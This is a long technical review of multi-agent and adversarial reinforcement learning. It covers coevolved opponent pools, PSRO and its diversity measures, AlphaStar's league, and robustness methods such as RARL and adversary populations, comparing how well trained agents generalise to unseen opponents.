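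Strong opponents can raise an evolved strategy's average payoff. In the three-level game, evolved strategies earned a higher average payoff against test opponents selected from 10,000 strategies than against those selected from 50 or 100. The opponents from the larger draws tended to return cooperation, which raised both players' payoffs. Evolved strategies were less cooperative in the four-level game, and their payoffs fell against strong opponents.

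The opponents in both samples come from outside training, since they were drawn at random and not coevolved. Their variety is limited, though, because they all use the same kind of lookup table as the learner and can react only to the previous round. No one trained an opponent against a finished strategy.

### Diverse populations and combined specialists

The 2009 study used these tests to check the common assumption that keeping a coevolving population diverse produces better players. In the four-level game, it compared ordinary coevolution with several ways of maintaining diversity, including Rosin and Belew's competitive fitness sharing and Cartlidge and Bullock's reduced virulence.

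Implicit fitness sharing repeatedly draws a few strategies, plays them all against another member of the population, and gives credit only to the one that does best. Pareto coevolution treats every member of the population as a separate test, and ranks one strategy above another only if the first does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The simplest method raises the mutation rate, at most from 5% to 25%.

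Chong and colleagues measured the win rates of the best single strategy and of the top five combined. The combined score is the percentage of opponents that at least one of the five can beat. It assumes a perfect gating mechanism, which always picks whichever of the five does best against the current opponent. The table gives average win rates in per cent over 30 runs. For the two fitness-sharing methods, it shows the version that chooses opponents unlike one another.

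| Method | Best strategy, random opponents | Five combined, random opponents | Best strategy, strong opponents | Five combined, strong opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coevolution | 61.6 | 73.7 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| Competitive fitness sharing | 90.0 | 95.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| Implicit fitness sharing | 55.3 | 91.7 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Pareto coevolution | 69.4 | 91.6 | 36.0 | 63.8 |
| Reduced virulence | 44.9 | 68.2 | 12.8 | 26.3 |
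| 25% mutation rate | 46.8 | 81.9 | 17.7 | 49.0 |

More diversity did not reliably produce a better individual. Increasing the mutation rate to 25% raised, from 0.18 to 0.59, the share of table entries in which two strategies differed, but the best strategy got worse. Implicit fitness sharing also produced much more varied populations without improving the best individual.

Diversity showed more benefit in the combined scores. Against random opponents, the top five strategies from implicit fitness sharing between them beat 92%, although the best one alone beat only 55%, because they had specialised in different opponents. Pareto coevolution and the highest mutation rates also improved the combined score significantly. Against strong opponents, only competitive fitness sharing and Pareto coevolution did significantly better than ordinary coevolution.

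These combined scores are upper limits, because a real gating mechanism would have to identify each opponent from its play and might lose points while doing so. The scores may be more useful for judging the populations as training pools. A population whose members beat many different opponents between them could expose many different weaknesses in a learner, even if no member is a strong player alone. The study did not train new learners against these populations, so it didn't test this.

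Competitive fitness sharing did best on every measure, but diverse behaviour doesn't explain its success. Nearly all of its strategies defected most of the time, and they differed mainly in parts of their tables that they never used. A strategy that always defects can't earn less than its opponent, and it has the highest possible win rate under this scoring rule. Rewarding rare victories pushed the population towards constant defection. The result is weak evidence about games without such a dominant strategy, or about the prisoner's dilemma scored by payoff, where two constant defectors earn 1 point a round instead of 4.

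### Random and coevolved opponents in Othello

An obvious way to achieve a high average against random opponents is to train against them. Chong and colleagues tried this in 2012 with Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of their own. The player with more discs at the end wins. Each player in the study consisted of 64 weights, one per square. For every legal move, it added the weights of the squares it would hold, subtracted those its opponent would hold, and chose the move with the highest total. A "random opponent" in these studies is a player with random weights, not one that makes random moves.

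With ordinary coevolution, the best players won 74.5% of their games as black against 50,000 random opponents. When fitness was instead the win rate against 50 new random opponents each generation, which takes about the same number of games, the figure rose to 82.2%. With 5,000 opponents per generation it reached 89.9%, but this required a hundred times as many games. Results for white were similar, and the large swings in performance typical of coevolution disappeared.

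However, the test opponents came from the same random generator as the opponents used to train some of the players. They were same-source opponents for those players, but outside opponents for the coevolved ones.

Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, repeated the comparison and added a second test. They trained players in five ways, with 120 runs of each and a million games per run. The first method used only random opponents. The second was ordinary coevolution in a single population, and the third used two populations, with one evolving to expose differences between the learners in the other. The last two replaced half the coevolved opponents with random ones. The final players then played random opponents and, in a round-robin tournament, the players from the other four methods. The table gives their average scores in per cent, with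 a draw worth half a win.

| Training opponents | Against random opponents | In the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Two populations, half random | 86.4 | 51.3 |
| One population, half random | 83.6 | 54.9 |
| One population only | 80.3 | 50.0 |
| Two populations only | 80.0 | 46.2 |

Players trained only on random opponents tied for first place on one test and came fourth of five on the other. To find out why, Jaśkowski and colleagues generated 500,000 random players and rated each by its results against other random players, which took a billion games. They then grouped the random players by strength and measured how each type of trained player did against each group. They call the resulting curve a performance profile.

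The profiles show that players trained on random opponents did very well against weak opponents, but their scores fell faster than the others' as the opponents got stronger. They lost their lead over the players from one half-random population against opponents who scored about 68% against random players. Such opponents are rare in a random sample, so they hardly affect the average. None of the 500,000 sampled opponents reached 80%, whereas the trained players in the tournament averaged between 80% and 87%. Training on random opponents therefore gave players almost no practice against opponents as strong as those in the tournament.

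The differences in the tournament were modest, with the best method beating the randomly trained players by 56.3% to 43.7%. The tournament was not neutral either, because all four rivals of the randomly trained players had learned from coevolved opponents. The randomly trained players may have lost partly because that style of play was unfamiliar to them. But the profiles show that they were also weak against stronger random players, which had not coevolved, so unfamiliar style probably doesn't fully explain their losses.

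Adding random opponents improved both kinds of coevolution on both tests. This is surprising because most random players were too weak to challenge a well-trained one. Jaśkowski and colleagues suggest that random opponents may prevent forgetting, as the random player seems to have done in Singh's tile-claiming game, but did not test this.

Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2013), in *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning*, compared coevolution with training against a single hand-made Othello player. They used more capable players, with up to 8,748 weights, that looked up values for patterns of discs on small groups of squares. Both methods also used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value a player gives a position towards the value of the next position.

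Players evolved against the hand-made opponent scored about 80% against it, while the coevolved players scored between 65% and 70%. One player from the first group reached 87.1% and went to the top of the Othello League, an online ranking based on games against that same opponent. But the coevolved players did better against other opponents, both in a tournament between methods and against 14 of the best players that other people had submitted to the League, where they took first place much more often.

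The League entries are outside opponents from many different developers, so this is stronger evidence of generalisation than a test against opponents with random weights. The hand-made opponent made 10% of its moves at random during training, so its games varied, but this evidently did not replace training against opponents with different strategies.

### Rare opponents and the worst case

Jaśkowski and colleagues argue that choosing between a good average score and a good score against strong players requires knowing how often each kind of opponent occurs in the real world, which is difficult. Chong and colleagues' framework measures the expected score for a given distribution of opponents. Sampling strong opponents changes that distribution, but the result is still an average.

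An average from a random sample can't establish the worst case. Suppose a learner in the four-level prisoner's dilemma beats every opponent except one in 10,000. Its true win rate is 99.99%, yet about 1.7 million strategies beat it. A test with 2,000 random opponents has an 82% chance of including none of them (0.9999<sup>2000</sup> ≈ 0.82). A 95% chance of including at least one would require about 30,000 opponents, and that one would probably appear as a single loss among thousands of wins.

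An adversary trained against the learner can search for one of those 1.7 million strategies directly, as adversaries later did against Go programs.

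## Why the pool has to cover the space of strategies, 2017 to 2023

Training against a pool can protect a learner from a rare opponent if the pool contains a similar one. The match has to be closer when small differences between opponents can change the learner's score sharply.

### The covering argument

Let U(o) be the learner's score against opponent o, and let d(o, p) be the distance between opponents o and p, for example the share of situations in which they act differently. Assume that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that every possible opponent lies within a distance r of some member of the pool. Now take any opponent o and the pool member p nearest to it:

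U(o) ≥ U(p) − L·d(o, p) ≥ U(p) − Lr

U(p) is at least the learner's worst score in the pool, so the learner's score against any opponent is never more than Lr below that worst score. For example, if L is 0.5, r is 0.2, and the learner wins at least 80% of its games against every pool member, then it wins at least 70% against any opponent.

The bound is sometimes exact. Against a pool of Rock and Scissors, a policy that plays Rock two thirds of the time and Paper one third scores a third of a point against either member. If the distance between two opponents is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other, Paper is at a distance of 1 from the pool. The policy's scores against the three moves span one point, so L is 1 and the bound is 1/3 − 1 = −2/3, which is the policy's actual score against Paper.

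A pool also covers mixtures of its members. If an opponent picks a pool member at random before each game, the learner's expected score is an average of its scores against those members, which can't be lower than the lowest of those scores. So r only has to be the distance to the nearest mixture. This is why three opponents are enough in rock-paper-scissors, although there are infinitely many ways to mix the three moves.

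### Where the guarantee gives out

L depends on the learner as well as the game. A network might play well except after one odd opening move, when it plays very badly. Two opponents that differ only in that move would then get opposite results, and nothing in ordinary training prevents a neural network from reacting this abruptly. In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about mazes, where a slight difference in policy can change the reward enormously. If L is 100 and scores run from 0 to 1, the bound is useless unless r is below 0.01, even for a learner that never loses to the pool.

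Getting r that low takes many opponents. Suppose d numbers between 0 and 1 describe an opponent, such as how early it attacks and how much it holds back for defence. For every possible opponent to be within 0.05 of some pool member on every number, the pool needs ten values of each number, or 10<sup>d</sup> members in all. That is 100 members for two numbers and ten billion for ten. A neural network has far more than ten weights, though many differences between networks don't affect results. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the results of many games have a simple structure with few dimensions, which gives some reason to hope that the relevant d is small.

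Training also usually maximises the average score, whereas the bound starts from the worst score. A learner that always beats 19 opponents and always loses to the twentieth has a mean win rate of 95%, but its worst score is 0, so the bound guarantees nothing however good the coverage. A mean win rate of m over n opponents implies only that the worst win rate is at least 1 − n(1 − m), so adding opponents improves coverage but makes the average less informative about the worst case. A mean of 99% implies a win rate of at least 80% against each of 20 opponents, but with 100 opponents it is compatible with losing every game to one of them.

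A learner may still succeed against opponents far from its pool if it has learned something that works generally, but the covering argument can't establish that it has.

### Policy-space response oracles

Nobody can lay out an even cover of a game as large as StarCraft, so practical methods add opponents where the current pool is weak. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general way of doing this called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Each player has a pool, which starts with a single policy that moves at random. The method then repeats four steps:

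1. Play the policies in each pool against those in the other and record the average scores in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to compute a mixture over each pool, for example a Nash equilibrium of the game in which a player's only choice is which pool policy to use.
3. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture, to approximate a best response.
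4. Add the new policies to the pools and play the games missing from the table.

A small game called RPS-X shows the process at work. It adds a fourth move, X, to rock-paper-scissors, and X beats each of the others but earns only 0.4 of a point for doing so. The game is symmetric, so one pool can serve both players. Starting from Rock, with exact best responses, PSRO goes through these rounds:

| Pool | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its score against the mixture |
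|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | One third each | X | 0.4 |
| All four | X | X | 0 |

In the last round nothing beats the mixture, so the process stops at an equilibrium of the full game. PSRO always reaches this point in a finite two-player zero-sum game if its best responses are exact, but it may have to add every strategy first. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, put the number of distinct strategies in tic-tac-toe at more than 10<sup>567</sup>. Reinforcement learning also finds only approximate best responses. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, point out that a limited training budget fills the pool with under-trained policies, and that the benefit of adding more policies tends to shrink.

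The choice of mixture in step 2 determines what the new policy learns. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives a form of self-play, and equal weights give an older method called fictitious play. An equilibrium mixture can give some pool members no weight. In the second round above, it gives none to Rock, so the new policy is Scissors, which loses to Rock. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to an equilibrium may generalise badly to parts of the game that the equilibrium never reaches, so they give every pool member a minimum probability.

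Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents depend on the partners they trained with. In a laser-tag game, two agents learned together and scored a point for each successful tag. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, then paired agents from separate runs. On the smallest of three maps, the pair's combined reward fell from 30.4 to 20.0, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map, the loss was 71.7%.

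A parallel version of PSRO, which trained ten levels of policies at once, cut these losses to 5.5% and 15.0%. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five, so going from five to ten made almost no difference. The opponents were same-source. The rewards also don't sum to zero, so the experiment measures how much agents depend on a familiar partner more than how well they resist an opponent trying to win.

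Lanctot and colleagues did test against outside opponents in Leduc poker. PSRO and its parallel version did better than neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method, against a set of fixed players that included a random one and a strong one computed by a different algorithm. But neural fictitious self-play had the lower exploitability by the end of training, meaning it was less vulnerable to a best response.

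Researchers are still extending PSRO. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes the simulated games, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write the policies as code.

### Cycles and the size of the pool

The number of opponents a learner needs depends on how cyclic the game is. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every policy v has a rating f(v), and its score against another policy w is f(v) − f(w). The opponent affects only the second term, so the same policy is best against everyone and a pool of one opponent is enough. In the cyclic part, every policy's average score over all possible opponents is zero, so doing better against some means doing worse against others.

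Each policy in a pool can be represented by its row in the payoff table, which lists its scores against the pool. The gamescape is the set of all mixtures of these rows. In a transitive game, the gamescape is a line. If n policies form a cycle in which each beats only the next, the gamescape has at least n − 2 dimensions, so long cycles bring back the problem of covering a high-dimensional space.

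Real games contain enormous cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this with strategies that use their early moves to exchange identity numbers. Each player decodes the other's number, looks up the intended winner in a table agreed in advance, and then plays to win or lose. If each player can send n bits before either result becomes impossible, some set of 2<sup>n</sup> strategies will produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all of them. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, or 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies.

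These strategies are bad at Go, and covering them all would be pointless as well as impossible. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling. Cycling is greatest at middling skill and shrinks towards the top, where few styles of play remain viable.

The analysis starts with an idealised game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within layers. Each round replaces one pool member with a strategy that beats all the current members. The process converges if the pool is at least as large as the widest layer. If the best member is above the widest layer, the pool only has to be as large as that member's layer. A learner that starts out skilled, perhaps by imitating people, can therefore use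 a smaller pool.

Actual games don't divide so neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into clusters instead. The top cluster contains the strategies used in an equilibrium of the whole game. Removing those and finding an equilibrium of what remains gives the next cluster, and so on. They prove that if the pool contains one complete cluster, any policy that beats every pool member must come from a higher cluster. The cluster's equilibrium mixture at least ties on average with any policy from the same cluster or a lower one, so no such policy can beat every member of the cluster.

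The pool only has to cover the styles of play at one level of skill, which is a much weaker requirement than covering the whole game. The guarantee is also weaker. There may be no policy that beats every pool member, and training may fail to find one that exists. A higher cluster is better only as a group, so one of its members can still lose to a particular strategy from a much lower cluster. The theorem is about getting stronger, and it doesn't rule out an obscure, otherwise weak opponent that wins every time.

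Czarnecki and colleagues tested the effect of pool size using players sampled from nine real games, usually about 1,000 per game. They started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest pool member with the weakest player that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled, but beyond a critical size the pool reached the strongest player in almost every game. In the Disc game, a purely cyclic game invented for research, pools of every size kept cycling.

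### Ways to measure diversity

PSRO adds a policy that scores well against the current mixture, but that policy may be nearly identical to one already in the pool. Many variants therefore also reward a new policy for differing from those in the pool. Liu and colleagues distinguish differences in what policies do from differences in the scores they get.

One way to compare behaviour is to measure how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. This is impractical in a large game, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with two networks. The first is random and fixed, and the second is trained to predict the first's output on the situations and actions the pool already produces. The second network predicts poorly on unfamiliar situations and actions, and the new policy earns a bonus for producing them. The weakness of any such measure is that policies can behave differently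 in ways that don't matter. It could reward agents that "lose in new and surprising ways," which Balduzzi and colleagues say don't interest them.

Score-based measures compare rows of the payoff table. A new policy counts as different if its row lies far outside the gamescape, the set of all mixtures of the existing rows. These measures can miss differences in behavior, because two very different policies can have identical scores against the opponents currently in the table. Liu and colleagues reward differences in both behavior and scores, while ROMANCE, a later method that evolves attackers, uses its own measure.

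Determinant-based measures score the pool as a whole. A determinant gives the volume that a set of rows spans, which is large when the rows point in different directions and zero when two are the same. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measures diversity as the expected size of a random subset of the pool, drawn with probability proportional to the squared volume its rows span. This expected size equals the sum of λ<sub>i</sub>/(1 + λ<sub>i</sub>), where M is the payoff table and λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and so on are the eigenvalues of MM<sup>T</sup>.

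For Rock alone the measure is 0, because Rock only ties with itself. For Rock and Paper both eigenvalues are 1, which gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Adding Scissors makes the eigenvalues 3, 3 and 0, for a total of 1.5. Adding a second Paper instead makes them 2, 2 and 0, for a total of 1.33, so an exact copy raises the measure two thirds as much as Scissors does. The measure rises because the copy is also a new opponent in the table, which gives the existing differences more weight, whereas adding a copy doesn't change the gamescape.

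Perez Nieves and colleagues tested their diversity measure on a table of results between 888 policies from AlphaStar's training. PSRO with the diversity bonus used fewer than 50 of these policies to reach the lowest exploitability of the methods compared, and it kept improving after the others had levelled off. This is good evidence that a small, varied pool can represent a much larger one. But the best response in this test could only use policies in the table, so the test didn't measure how the pool would fare against a new StarCraft opponent trained to win.

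Balduzzi and colleagues had earlier encouraged diversity through the choice of opponents. Their rectified version of PSRO trains each policy in the equilibrium only against opponents that it beats or ties, so that it builds on its strengths. It produced stronger populations than plain PSRO in both games they tested, one of which was Colonel Blotto, where players divide ten coins between three areas and try to win the most areas.

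The same rule fails in RPS-X. Once the pool holds Rock, Paper and Scissors, Rock trains only against Rock and Scissors. Rock averages 0.5 against those two and X averages 0.4, so the best response is another Rock. The same happens to Paper and Scissors. Perez Nieves and colleagues point out that the method therefore stops without finding X, which beats all three.

### More diversity without less exploitability

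All these score-based methods try to enlarge the gamescape. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower exploitability. Their counterexample is a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which the first player has three extra moves (strong Rock, strong Paper and strong Scissors), each of which also beats its ordinary version. The first player's pool contains Scissors, strong Rock and strong Paper, and the other player's pool contains Rock and Paper but not yet Scissors. The table shows the first player's scores, and its last two rows are candidates for the next addition.

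| Policy | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors (not in the pool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong Rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong Paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: strong Scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half Rock, half strong Rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Against Rock and Paper, strong Scissors gets the same scores as Scissors, so a score-based measure treats it as a copy. The other candidate's scores lie outside the gamescape, so the measure ranks it above strong Scissors. But that candidate has no real advantage, because strong Rock does at least as well against every move.

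The best mixture of the original three policies guarantees the first player 0.2 points per game whatever the opponent plays. Adding strong Scissors raises this to 0.33, while adding the other candidate leaves it at 0.2. Scissors and strong Scissors differ only against an opponent that the pool lacks, so a score-based measure can't detect the difference. This is a weakness in a method meant to prepare agents for unseen opponents.

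Yao and colleagues propose measuring the policies themselves. The policy hull is the set of all mixtures of the pool's policies, the same set that the covering argument covers automatically. They define population exploitability as the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture in the pools. Enlarging the policy hull never raises population exploitability, which reaches zero when the hull includes an equilibrium.

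Their version of PSRO trains each new policy to maximise its score against the opponent's mixture plus λ times its distance from the nearest mixture of the policies in its own pool. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the situations that come up in play. Finding the nearest mixture exactly would be slow, so they sample some mixtures and use the closest.

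This fixes the case of strong Scissors, which is a new policy whatever its scores. But not every increase in diversity is useful. Adding ordinary Rock to the pool in the example would also enlarge the hull, but the guarantee would stay at 0.2 because strong Rock is always at least as good. The score term in the objective has to steer training away from such additions, and Yao and colleagues found that the best value of λ varied between games.

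In five runs per method, their version reached lower exploitability than other forms of PSRO in Leduc poker and on the table of 888 AlphaStar policies. The eight-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, was too large to calculate exploitability exactly, so they played the final agents against each other. Their agent won 58% to 64% of its games against agents from three other versions of PSRO. None of these opponents had trained to beat it.

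### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar combined a large pool with agents whose whole job was to find what the pool had missed. Its networks first learned from human games and then trained in a league with three types of agent, which Zhang and colleagues describe:

| Agent | Trains against | Joins the pool | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and the whole pool | Past versions join | No |
| Main exploiter | Main agents only | After reaching a high win rate or a set number of training steps | Each time it joins |
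| League exploiter | The whole pool | After reaching a high win rate | Sometimes |

A main exploiter looks for any strategy that beats the main agent, however badly it might do against others. A league exploiter looks for weaknesses that the whole league shares. When either succeeds, a frozen copy of it goes into the pool, and the main agent must learn to counter it. Resetting the exploiter restarts its search, so it is less likely to keep refining the same strategy.

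The league also moves the main agent's training away from the plain average by using prioritised fictitious self-play, which gives the agent more games against the pool members it struggles to beat. The learner that beats 19 opponents and always loses to the twentieth would play every game against the twentieth if its chance of meeting an opponent were proportional to its loss rate against that opponent.

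In PSRO, the equilibrium may give some opponents no weight, and the result is a mixture of policies. A league instead produces a single main agent, which should beat everyone in the population, according to *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023).

A training pool benefits from specialists with pronounced strengths, and its exploiters can be very uneven, but the agent that will face unseen opponents must not have a serious weakness. This difference reconciles two findings that seem to conflict. The reasoning behind rectified PSRO applies to the pool: Balduzzi and colleagues argued that a population becomes less varied when it works on its weaknesses, because training Rock against Paper makes it more like Scissors. The other finding applies to the agent. According to Perez Nieves and colleagues, AlphaStar's developers found that overcoming weaknesses mattered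 more than amplifying strengths.

The final agents played online against people. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. Google DeepMind's 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, calls it the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. Human players come from outside the training league and play in many styles, so these results are much stronger evidence of strength against unseen opponents than a win rate within that league. They don't measure how a frozen AlphaStar would fare against an adversary that had thousands of games to find a flaw.

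The exploiters simulate such adversaries during training, but the main agent learns to handle only the weaknesses they find. Training three types of agent also takes much more computation, as Zhang and colleagues note. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave each exploiter a specific goal and found that this made it much better at spotting weaknesses, both in the main agent and across the league. The original exploiters had evidently missed some of these weaknesses.

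## Deep reinforcement learning against one adversary and against several, 2017 to 2025

Several research groups have trained learners with much simpler methods than AlphaStar's league, using either one adversary or a group whose members differed only in their random starting weights. Their results are a baseline for evolved pools because they show what a pool can do without any effort to make it diverse.

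### A single adversary that applies forces

A robot trained in simulation may fall over in the real world if its weight or the floor's friction was slightly wrong in the simulator. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats such errors as extra forces on the robot. Higher friction, for instance, acts like a force at the foot that opposes its motion. The paper's method, RARL, trains an adversary to apply such forces while the learner practises its task. The adversary pushes the foot of a simulated hopping robot, or both feet of a two-legged walker.

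The adversary's reward is the negative of the learner's. Let R(μ, ν) be the learner's expected total reward when it uses policy μ and the adversary uses policy ν. The learner's objective is then:

max<sub>μ</sub> min<sub>ν</sub> R(μ, ν)

For each μ, the inner minimum is the reward against the worst possible adversary, and the goal is to find the μ that maximizes it. Solving this exactly is impractical, so RARL trains the learner for a number of updates against a frozen adversary, then trains the adversary against the frozen learner, and repeats. If the adversary never changed, the learner could overfit to it, as it could to any fixed opponent. The designer also caps the adversary's force, since unlimited force could make the task impossible.

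Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies against an adversary (RARL) on each of five simulated robots and compared them with policies trained without one. Even with no disturbance at test time, the best RARL policy scored 7% higher on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, and 8% higher on the walker. On the other three robots, the best policies were about equal. RARL's policies also held up better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction.

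In one test, Pinto and colleagues froze each trained policy, trained a new adversary to disturb it, and found that RARL's policies scored higher than the baseline policies. This is a weak comparison because the baseline policies had never experienced such forces. The test also doesn't show how much a RARL policy's score drops when a new adversary replaces the one it trained with.

### Adversaries against finished self-play agents

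In a game between two robots, an adversary can only move its own body, not push on its victim's joints at will. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether that was enough to beat agents trained by self-play. Other researchers had trained the victims for 680 to 1,360 million steps (a step is one observation and one action) against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained against the frozen victims for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. They had no access to the victims' network weights and received a reward only at the end of each game.

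In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary self-play blocker won 47% of its games, while the adversary, playing as the blocker, won 86%. The adversary dropped to the ground and lay there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical position. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games, but beat the adversary in 99%. So the adversary had been winning because of what the runner saw. Neither the normal runner nor the blinded one is better against both opponents, even though the game looks like a plain contest of skill.

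Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why the runner lost to the adversary. Blockers that moved at random or stayed still were also unlike anything the runner met in training, yet each won less than 1% of its games. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the victim's network during normal games. Under this model, the activity during games against the random opponent was almost as improbable as during games against the adversary. Filling a pool with random odd behaviour is therefore unlikely to produce opponents that can beat the victim, so researchers have to search for them.

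The attack was less effective in other games. A sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary there learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponent did. The attack did poorly with four-legged wrestlers, which observe their opponent as 15 numbers instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that agents with larger observations are easier to attack. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of observation size.

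As a defence, Gleave and colleagues continued training the runner against the adversary that had beaten it. This cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. They then trained a second runner against a pool of both blockers, picking one at random for each game. The adversary again won only about 10% of games, while the ordinary blocker won about ten percentage points more than it had against the original runner.

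Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on both hardened runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they could also beat the original runner. Testing against only the first adversary would have made the defence look successful. Hardening did help somewhat, because the new adversaries had to trip the runner physically instead of confusing it from a distance. They suggested continually adding new opponents to a population, though defended Go programs later lost to newly trained adversaries as well.

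### Wind from two directions

Vinitsky and colleagues argued in 2020 that one adversary can't teach a robot enough, even in RARL's setting, where the adversary applies forces directly. Their example is a robot walking east while the adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean against it and may topple when the wind stops.

Adding a second adversary can change the robot's best response. Suppose the wind pushes with a force of 1 and the robot applies a sideways force c, with north as positive. Against a single adversary that pushes south, the robot does best by pushing north with a force of 1, for a total of 0. If the wind stops, the total becomes 1, and if it reverses, the total becomes 2. Now suppose the robot faces one of two adversaries with equal probability, one pushing south and the other north, and can't tell which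 is present. The squared total force averages ((c − 1)² + (c + 1)²)/2 = c² + 1, which is lowest when c is 0. The robot now does best by applying no sideways force, so the total force on it is never more than 1.

RARL trains only one adversary policy, but the best adversary may be a mixture of policies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such a mixture could blow from the north in some episodes and from the south in others. A single policy could also do this in principle, but standard policy networks either choose one fixed action in each situation or draw a random action at every step. Random gusts roughly cancel out over an episode, so they can't prepare the robot for a strong, steady wind from an unknown side.

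Vinitsky and colleagues call their method RAP, for robustness via adversary populations. Each adversary adds its own action to the learner's, up to a quarter of the learner's maximum. With θ for the learner's network weights and φ<sub>i</sub> for those of adversary i, the objective is:

max<sub>θ</sub> min<sub>φ<sub>1</sub>, …, φ<sub>n</sub></sub> (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> R(θ, φ<sub>i</sub>)

The algorithm runs as follows:

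1. Give the learner and all n adversaries random starting weights.
2. For each episode in a batch, pick an adversary uniformly at random and run it with the learner until the episode ends.
3. Update the learner on all the episodes, and each adversary only on the episodes in which it took part.
4. Repeat with a new batch until training converges.

The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far a policy can change at once.

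The objective does not reward the adversaries for differing from one another. Each φ<sub>i</sub> appears in only one term of the sum, so each adversary looks for the strongest attack on the current learner, and if the learner has only one weakness, they may all converge on it. Variety has to come from the random starting weights and noise in the updates. The learner's training also adds some pressure toward variety, since a robot that has learned to lean against one adversary's force becomes more vulnerable to a push from the other side.

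Vinitsky and colleagues tested the learners for overfitting by repeating the training with different random seeds and swapping adversaries between runs. Learners trained with one adversary scored well against that adversary but very badly against one from any other run. Learners trained with three did well against adversaries from any run.

These opponents were same-source and had trained against other learners, so the test doesn't establish that RAP resists an adversary trained specifically against it. The three-adversary runs may also have produced weaker adversaries, because each adversary played in only a third of the episodes. Vinitsky and colleagues raise this possibility and point to a second test that involved no adversaries.

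### Changed friction, and the case for stopping at three

In the second test, the robots faced eight new combinations of high and low friction on different parts of their bodies. The comparison included domain randomisation, an older method that varies the simulator's settings from one episode to the next. Here it varied mass and overall friction, within the ranges the researchers also used to tune each method. The table gives average rewards over the eight combinations and ten training runs.

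| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries instead of one helped a lot on Hopper, modestly on Half-Cheetah and hardly at all on Ant, where one adversary did about as well as three or five. A single adversary was also unreliable. Under milder changes, which altered mass and friction for the whole robot, Hopper scored 1,094 with one adversary and 1,182 with none. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that a single adversary worked better for Pinto and colleagues because they chose by hand which joints it could push.

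Domain randomisation did best on two robots, but on the third, Half-Cheetah, it did far worse than training without an adversary. The robot's friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times the normal value, and the learner specialised in the lowest values at the expense of the rest. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. It depends on someone choosing a sensible range, whereas RAP needs only a limit on the adversaries' force.

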